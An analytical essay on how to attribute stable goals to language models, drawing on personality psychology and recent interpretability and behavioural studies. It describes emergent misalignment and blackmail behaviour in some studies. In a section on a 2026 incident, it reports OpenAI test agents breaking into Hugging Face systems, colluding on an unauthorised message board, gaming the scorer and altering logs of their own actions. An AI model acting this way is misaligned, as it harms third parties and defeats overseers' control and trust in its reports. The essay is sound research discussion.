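Researchers can look inside a network as Allport couldn't look inside a person. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so alongside tests of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a full view of mazes drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

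The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The researchers ran each of 300 mazes ten times, so they would probably have noticed a large effect. A habit such as "usually move right" can't account for the model's success, because it would have led to more wrong moves when the maze was rotated.

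In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent if it had no preference between the routes.

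The route with the key was no longer than the other, so choosing it is compatible with wanting only to reach the goal. The model reached the goal less often with the key there (71.4 per cent of runs) than in an identical maze without it (75.5 per cent), but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could be due to chance. The wrong moves towards the key in the maze without a door are harder to reconcile with wanting only to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, to predict what the model will do we need both a goal, which fits its behaviour in the rotated mazes, and habits triggered by particular objects, which fit its response to the useless key.

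The researchers next trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Using activations recorded before the model had reasoned about its move, the better type of probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe reconstructed. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate map of the maze, not from the lack of a goal.

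That is plausible, but the 58 per cent should be compared with chance. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move could easily be right in a slightly different maze. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one (about 87 against 82.5 per cent, averaged across maze sizes).

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use at that point. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with activations from a maze with a different start or goal position. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The map may well influence the model's moves, but Arghal and colleagues say they have not yet established how.

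### Turning a trait up and down

Zhang and colleagues were more successful at changing behaviour. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many "features", few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with opposite reactions, one high on the trait and one low. They looked for features that were active much more often for one reaction than the other, and tested whether adding or subtracting such a feature changed the model's answers as expected.

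The researchers ended up with one feature per trait. The one for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. When they reworded the sentences, the numbers were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't simply respond to particular words. The neuroticism feature was less robust. The gap between its counts for the two kinds of reaction fell from 274 sentences to 151 after the rewording.

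Zhang and colleagues then asked the model for advice in a separate set of everyday situations, with several options to choose from. The table gives the percentage of valid answers in which it chose an option that was high on the trait:

| Trait | Feature turned down | Unaltered model | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Conscientiousness | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 45 | 66 |
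| Neuroticism | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| Openness | 52 | 52 | 54 |

At least 94 per cent of the answers remained valid, so the changes didn't come from breaking the model. The changes in extraversion and neuroticism were substantial, and they occurred in situations that the researchers hadn't used to find the features. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to Allport's functional equivalence, in which one inner state affects responses to many different situations. But the scores are averages, so a feature could have a strong effect in some situations and none in others.

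The openness score hardly changed. A prompt describing an open or a closed personality changed it much more, to 62 or 40 per cent, so the model can give more or less open answers without relying much on this feature. If the model has a single representation of openness, Zhang and colleagues probably didn't find it.

They also applied the features to a test of social skills and report changes that match research on people. More agreeableness, for example, improved anger management but lowered performance on several tasks that required self-assertion. These matches are weaker evidence than the table because, with five traits and many skills, a few of the changes are likely to agree with some published finding about people by chance.

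Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that this kind of influence can depend on the prompt. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and used the results to find a direction in its activations for each trait. They then asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Pushing its activations along the extraversion direction moved its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the same push had no visible effect in either direction. The push also had little effect on the model's answers to open questions, although the researchers judged those only by reading them.

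An intervention like this shows that a representation can influence behaviour, but not that it explains what the model normally does. Alcohol makes many people more talkative, but sober people differ in talkativeness for other reasons. When Zhang and colleagues turned the extraversion feature down, extraverted answers fell only from 45 to 40 per cent, so most of those answers seem to have had other sources, though a stronger intervention might have reduced them further. A preference for extraverted answers is also not a goal. Better evidence of a goal would be that changing one representation made a system seek a different outcome and find different ways to reach it as circumstances changed.

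Frising and Balcells's result also means we can't simply assume that what holds in one context holds in all of them. Suppose engineers find a direction in a network that makes the network deceive users when the engineers amplify it in a test. They would know that the network can represent something that leads to deception, but not whether that representation is active in ordinary use or whether a different prompt would override it.

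### Goals that belong to a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that an AI assistant's goals mostly belong to a character that the network portrays. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

Marks and colleagues start from the way companies build assistants. A network first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it by or about people. Modelling a character's beliefs and aims helps to predict what that character will do next, so the network learns to portray many kinds of character. Further training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Similarly, a fictional detective's wish to catch the murderer helps readers predict the next chapter, although the novelist's own aim may only be to finish the book.

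On this account, training a network to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The two behaviours seem to have almost nothing in common, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious. When the request explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is merely obedient, and models trained on those examples did not become broadly malicious.

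The second result is more informative because nearly the same code had very different effects depending on what it implied about its writer. This is difficult to explain if the models had only learned a habit of writing bad code. Without such evidence, explaining behaviour by character could easily become as flexible as a profile with unlimited conditions, since almost anything a model does will suit some character.

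Evidence from inside the networks also supports this account. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that controls much of this malicious behaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. But Marks and colleagues warn that features a network reuses from its early training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would miss more of the new features and overestimate the evidence for this account.

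Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network may have alien aims of its own and portray the character only while that serves them. At the other, it may have no aims and run the character as an operating system runs a program. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. They take this as evidence against the network having strong aims of its own, since such aims should also appear outside conversations.

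Another of their experiments supports the opposite view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for help with a harmless probability problem or with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88 per cent of the time, and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of this test, the network without the further training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's words. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into whatever else the network writes.

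Marks and colleagues also accept that much longer training after the first stage might produce aims that no character accounts for, although they did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025. Even simple training could produce behaviour that no character intends. They imagine a network that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray a version of Alice who lies, or to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the assistant will mislead every user who asks about the Olympics, although neither character intends to, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.

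## When is it justified to attribute a stable goal to a trained network?

The person-situation debate suggests a rule for anyone who wants to attribute a goal to a trained network. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. People have real dispositions, but these show most reliably in the kinds of situation where people have shown them before.
2. What a trained network does depends on its context at least as much as what a person does.
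3. Attributing a goal to a network, like attributing a trait to a person, predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has observed yet.
4. So anyone who attributes a goal to a network should say which contexts the attribution covers, and should have evidence from contexts of those kinds.

An engineer who followed this rule would say that her program heads for the coin in mazes of a certain design, not that it wants the coin. She would try other designs before claiming more.

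The evidence that people are sensitive to context is good. At Carleton, students' conscientious behaviour was stable when the same situation recurred but only weakly related between situations. The evidence that networks are at least as sensitive is more mixed. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that people's results stayed much the same across different versions of a personality questionnaire, while language models' results changed with the wording and the context. But Meyer and colleagues found that such questionnaires mostly measure a model's preference for high or low numbers, so unstable answers needn't mean unstable conduct. Irrelevant stories changed a small model's moral choices a great deal and GPT-4.1's much less. In records of agents at work, most habits that were stable within one type of task carried over to other types.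 The claim that networks are at least as sensitive to context as people is therefore well supported for self-descriptions and doubtful for the working style of large models. The argument only requires that context matters enough for nobody to assume consistency without checking.

Several researchers have drawn parts of the comparison. Shaw and colleagues mention the debate without taking a side and conclude that alignment work should pay more attention to context. Zhang and colleagues borrow Funder's division of the subject into persons, situations and behaviours. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), on adjusting a model's personality to the situation, cites Newcomb's camp study and the Carleton study, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites Mischel and Shoda. These works concern personality and moral judgement, so a rule about goals based on their findings is an inference.

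People already make attributions that break the rule. For instance, Meyer and colleagues mention studies that use questionnaire answers as evidence that models hold stable, liberal-leaning political views. Someone who accepts the argument would want to know which languages, prompts and kinds of conversation a model leans that way in.

### One aim, different acts

The comparison between goals and traits is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers can measure talkativeness by counting words at a party and in a queue, because a talkative person is supposed to behave similarly in both. Someone with a goal does whatever the goal requires, which may mean opposite things in different circumstances, so a constant goal could produce inconsistent acts.

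Suppose that an assistant wants only the approval of whoever it is talking to. Ada likes detail and is happiest with answers of 500 words, while Bill is happiest with 100. The assistant therefore writes at length for Ada and briefly for Bill. Here it is alongside two others that care less about approval and would otherwise write 300 words for anybody:

| Concern for approval | Words for Ada | Words for Bill | Average |
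|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Some | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 300 |

Averaging answer lengths across readers makes the three assistants look identical. The correlation between the lengths of their answers to Ada and to Bill is −1, because whichever writes most for Ada writes least for Bill. A researcher who relied on this correlation would overlook the constant aim. But suppose she scores each answer by how far it is from the length its reader likes best. The assistant with no concern for approval then misses by 200 words both times, the next by 100 both times, and the last by 0 both times, so the correlation is +1. The assistants were consistent in how closely they matched each reader's preference, but the first correlation measured only the lengths they used to do so.

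This objection succeeds against anyone who takes low correlations between acts as evidence that a network has no goals. It has precedents in personality psychology. Allport thought that one trait could produce different acts, and Zhang and colleagues, following Funder, add that the same act can serve different functions in different situations. Mischel's if-then profiles also describe people who act differently in different situations for stable reasons. Someone who recorded only word counts would describe the approval-seeking assistant with such a profile: if Ada asks, it writes 500 words, and if Bill asks, it writes 100.

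Despite the objection, researchers still need to name contexts, because the table fits other explanations too. An assistant that obeys requests about length would produce the same figures if Ada and Bill had said what they liked. So would one that matches the length of the user's message, if Ada writes long messages and Bill short ones. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs users for whom they predict different replies, such as someone who writes long messages but is annoyed by long replies. She also needs to look beyond length. If the assistant praises Carol's bad poem because Carol wants praise, and argues with Dan because Dan enjoys an argument, a desire for approval explains much that matching length can't. If it adjusts its length for everybody but tells Carol the truth about her poem, approval matters to it only in a narrow range of choices, or not at all.

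The researcher must also find out what Ada and Bill prefer before she looks at the answers. Otherwise she could explain an answer of any length by assuming that the reader wanted that length, and the attribution would fit any behavior, as an if-then profile with unlimited conditions does.

The rule must therefore cover outcomes as well as acts. Someone who attributes a goal to a system should state the outcome, the contexts in which the system brings it about, and what would happen if the usual means stopped working. Finding new means when the old ones fail is much better evidence of a goal than repeating a successful act many times. The model that navigated mazes drawn in text passed this kind of test when researchers rotated the maze, but did less well when they left a useless key in it.

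### Three views of what an attribution claims

An assistant that wants Bill's approval will write briefly for him only if it has registered that he likes brevity. If it wrongly believed that he liked long answers, the same desire would lead it to write a long one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say that any two of beliefs, desires and actions help us work out the third, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They hold that a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps us predict what it does.

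On this view, animals are easier to interpret than language models. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so if it keeps returning to a cupboard, we can infer that it believes there is food inside. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the belief and the desire. In one of Smith and colleagues' experiments, a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. In another set of fictional scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it give its real identity. When Gemini says that it is Qwen, it might be playing a part, obeying its instructions or using false information accepted from the prompt, and the sentence is the same in each case. With a person, we can also check what he says against what he does, as when a shop assistant denies touching the till but has the money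 in his pocket. But if a model only converses, we can only compare its statements with each other.

Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the attribution predicts. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly isn't fooled, habit is the better explanation. The advice is good but harder to follow with a language model, because a prompt describing new circumstances may change the model's beliefs or start a role-play when the researcher meant to change only its incentives.

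Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises for that outcome. If a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards some cheese, we may say that it wants the cheese. But it could want this piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a maze with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same moves. If there is no cheese, or if every move leads to the same result, we can't tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. If there are two mice, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard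 conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

A single maze leaves the mouse's goal open, but that doesn't make the choice between attributions up to the observer. If we put cheese at one end of the maze and grain at the other, "wants cheese" and "wants food" predict different behavior, and two observers who disagree can watch which way the mouse goes. As with the frog and the black dots, we still can't settle any difference between goals that doesn't show in the situations we test, which is a good reason to state those situations.

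Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can do the same job. The experiment is weak evidence for that. They admit that the classifier may have been at fault, and other researchers have had more success with networks' activations. They would prefer to watch AI agents interact in realistic simulations without attributing any goals to them, which avoids disputes about which goal a system really has. But a simulation is useful only if it resembles the situations the system will later be in, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that people's uses of AI keep changing.

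Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of his work on scheming, is more willing to speak of goals, but he describes a spectrum. It runs from systems with brittle rules, which stop promoting their apparent goal when circumstances change slightly, to systems that adjust and keep promoting it. He puts people somewhere in the middle. Most of us can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which is closer to clean goal-directedness, but a bond trader may rely on instincts that serve her very well with bonds and would mislead her if she traded cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects something similar of AI, because companies want systems that can handle unfamiliar tasks, which favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, but also work quickly and efficiently in familiar settings, which favours local habits.

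Where a system lies on this spectrum determines how far evidence from one context carries over to another. If a system were perfectly clean, a few well-chosen tests might reveal what was in its goal slot, and we could expect it to pursue the same goal in any context. The argument from precedent would then be too cautious. In a messy system, the habits that serve the goal in one context may be absent in another, so we have to check whether they are present.

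Carlsmith adds that messiness could affect how well a schemer performs, because its values may not be cleanly separate from its abilities. He imagines two men who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred just likes the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals than the job allows. Conflicting values don't always hurt performance, since spies often work competently for governments they despise. But we can't assume that a schemer would do as well in training as a system that liked the work.

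Calling a network a schemer also attributes more to it than most goal attributions do. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who says only that a network is a tangle that reliably scores well in training, and who doesn't predict what it will pursue elsewhere. Someone who calls the network a schemer adds a claim about why it scores well. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly to its opponents, so it is reasonable to say that it tries to win, but nobody would conclude from this that it wins in order to gain power after training. Evidence for an attribution has to support what the attribution adds, and skill and persistence at a task are weak evidence of a plan that extends beyond it.

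Evidence from inside a network could help justify attributing a goal to it. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for saying that an internal state represents a belief. What researchers read from the state should be coherent, and it should usually be correct where the network ought to know the answer. The same method of reading the state should also work across subjects, and the network should use the state. Zare applies these conditions to work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail or flattery by altering its representations of emotions. That is good evidence that the model uses the representations, but the same method of reading them may not work in every subject. Claims about goals should face a similar test. Altering a representation should change which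 outcome the network pursues in many subjects, not only where researchers found the representation.

### How networks differ from people

Nearly all the figures in the person-situation debate are correlations over groups, because a trait is a difference between people. An engineer who wants to know whether one network will deceive its users needs to know how often that network deceives people in each kind of situation, not how it compares with other networks. Rankings can even mislead her. If every model lies about its mistakes when a deadline is close, and some lie more than others, the ranking may be very stable and the most honest model may still be untrustworthy.

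An engineer can start a model from exactly the same state thousands of times, whereas Mischel and Peake couldn't return a student to Monday morning to see whether she would attend the lecture again. If the model deceives the user in 300 runs out of 1,000, the true rate for that situation is very probably between 27 and 33 per cent. The engineer still can't predict the next run any better than those odds allow, just as watching boys at a camp for years wouldn't have made a single act easy to predict.

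Reruns are also worth less than they appear to be when the claim is a general one. Suppose the engineer writes ten scenarios and runs each 100 times, and that results from the same scenario correlate at .20 because they share its peculiarities. If n is the total number of runs, m the number per scenario and r the correlation, the runs are worth as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r) = 1,000 / (1 + 99 × .20) ≈ 48

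independent ones. A thousand different scenarios, run once each, would be worth the full thousand. This is the difference between temporal stability and cross-situational consistency again, and it is easy to forget when running the same prompt once more costs almost nothing.

People look consistent partly because they choose many of their situations. Users and developers choose most of a network's situations, and a company can move a model from answering homework questions to running office software in a day. Regularities observed in the old job may not appear in the new one. AI agents have more influence over their situations, because an agent whose first approach fails may try another and reach a situation that nobody planned to test.

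A prompt can also change the persona, so it is necessary to specify what has the goal. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) treat the network's weights, its standing instructions and any filters on its output as one system with one character. Their definition also covers a collection of AI systems that work together as one. It suits a company that sells the whole system, but they point out that many users will be able to get round a system's character, for example by changing its instructions or training it further. Anyone who attributes a goal to the network itself therefore needs evidence from many different prompts. A model may also respond to signs that someone is testing it, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about ordinary use.

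### Rare acts

Epstein's averages suited questions about what a person is usually like. Averages would also work well for describing some of the AI decisions that MacAskill and Davidson discuss, such as how a system answers people who ask whom to vote for. A slight lean in each answer could matter a great deal over hundreds of millions of conversations, and averaging is the right way to detect it. But MacAskill and Davidson also discuss decisions that may come up only once. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of American missiles, correctly judged it false and didn't pass it on. His superiors could have learned little about what he would do from his average conduct on quiet nights.

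Suppose a model does something disastrous every time it meets a certain situation, which arises once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tests the model on 10,000 ordinary tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the situation and recording a perfect score. Over its next 10 million tasks, the model will meet the situation about 100 times. Averaging over more ordinary tasks is an inefficient way to find the problem, because the disposition is perfectly reliable but almost never triggered.

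Testers therefore have to look for the situations in which a harmful act is most likely, much as Doris gave most weight to conditions that make good behaviour difficult. Zare argues similarly that outputs which please an evaluator don't show that a system is aligned, and asks for evidence that its dispositions persist under disturbance, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives. Zare also thinks that true character would require something like a body, a continuous history and a model of oneself, but the tests don't depend on that view. Even if a model does no harm in 1,000 independent runs of the right situation, its true rate of harm there could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

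How much evidence we need also depends on what we want to use it for. A single harmful act shows that a network can act that way in that context, which may be enough reason to stop using it there, whatever goal the act served. But one such act is poor evidence of a general harmful goal, just as stealing one coin is poor evidence of a dishonest character. To say that a network has no harmful goal, we would need evidence from every context where the goal might matter.

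### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first explained that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The investigation corrected Platformer's earlier account, as Platformer acknowledged.

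The revised attribution is more convincing because it takes the agents' beliefs into account. Many of them had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours they had a way to produce the right answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. An agent that wants to pass, already has the answer and expects such a check has good reason to study the scorer. The agents could have broken into Hugging Face either to steal answers or to study the scorer, and their belief about the check makes the second motive much more likely.

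The agents also pursued several quite different projects, each of which could have helped them pass, and switched between them as prospects changed. This pattern separated a goal from a habit in the example of Ada and Bill. It supports a fairly specific attribution: in hacking tests with impossible tasks, when they were in contact with many other agents and expected a strict scorer, these agents tried to get passing scores by means they knew were out of bounds.

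Wider attributions have much less support. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly took part. But most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, working on similar tasks in the same week and reading one another's messages, so the agents were far from independent. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, and these 533 were already using a board where most of the discussion was about cheating. The high participation rate may therefore partly reflect the setting and which agents were in it.

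In a short summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To conclude from this that Sol was less inclined to join, we would also need to know how many of its copies had the opportunity.

The agents gave several motives in their written reasoning. The most common was learning about the scorer, but some agents hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or get resources that the group could share. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and joined because it would help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. This looks like concern for the group, and it counts against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. However, the agents who organised these experiments looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that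 it had already lost its chance to score. If an agent thinks it has nothing to lose, its volunteering is only weak evidence of self-sacrifice.

It is also unclear whether the goal belonged to the individual agents or to the group. One agent coordinated much of the work, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments traceable to that agent. Some agents may have joined largely because they tend to follow requests in messages.

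Little in the records suggests scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The agents took a strong interest in altering the records of their own actions, but the reasoning the investigators read was about fooling the scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because Smith and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always faithfully explain its behaviour. The investigators also had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long records, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

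Researchers could learn more by putting copies of the model back into a sealed imitation of the same situation and changing one thing at a time. The predictions below are inferences from three possible goals and don't come from the investigation:

| Change to the situation | If an agent wants its own passing score | If it wants to help its peers | If it wants access to other systems for its own sake |
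|---|---|---|---|
| It has already passed, but its peers have not | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| It has no contact with other agents | May continue | Stops | May continue |
| Every agent learns that the scorer checks only the answer | Stops | Stops | Continues |

No single row separates all three goals, but the rows together do. The researchers would have to write down their predictions and then run each version many times. They would also have to confirm that the agent had understood the change, since an agent that still expected a strict scorer might keep attacking for its old reason. Real agents may well have a mixture of these goals, in which case the attack rates would fall without reaching zero.

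Even a clear result would apply only to hacking tests. To support a general claim about what the model wants, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other work, such as office tasks or scientific research, with different standing instructions, and with peers who object to cheating. They would also need to test other models to see how much of the behaviour any capable agent would show in that position. OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted access to it, so outsiders can't currently run these tests. Relevant records may already exist. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which was outside the investigation's scope. If those agents had solvable tasks and still worked together to cheat, the impossible tasks in July would explain less of the attack than they now seem to.
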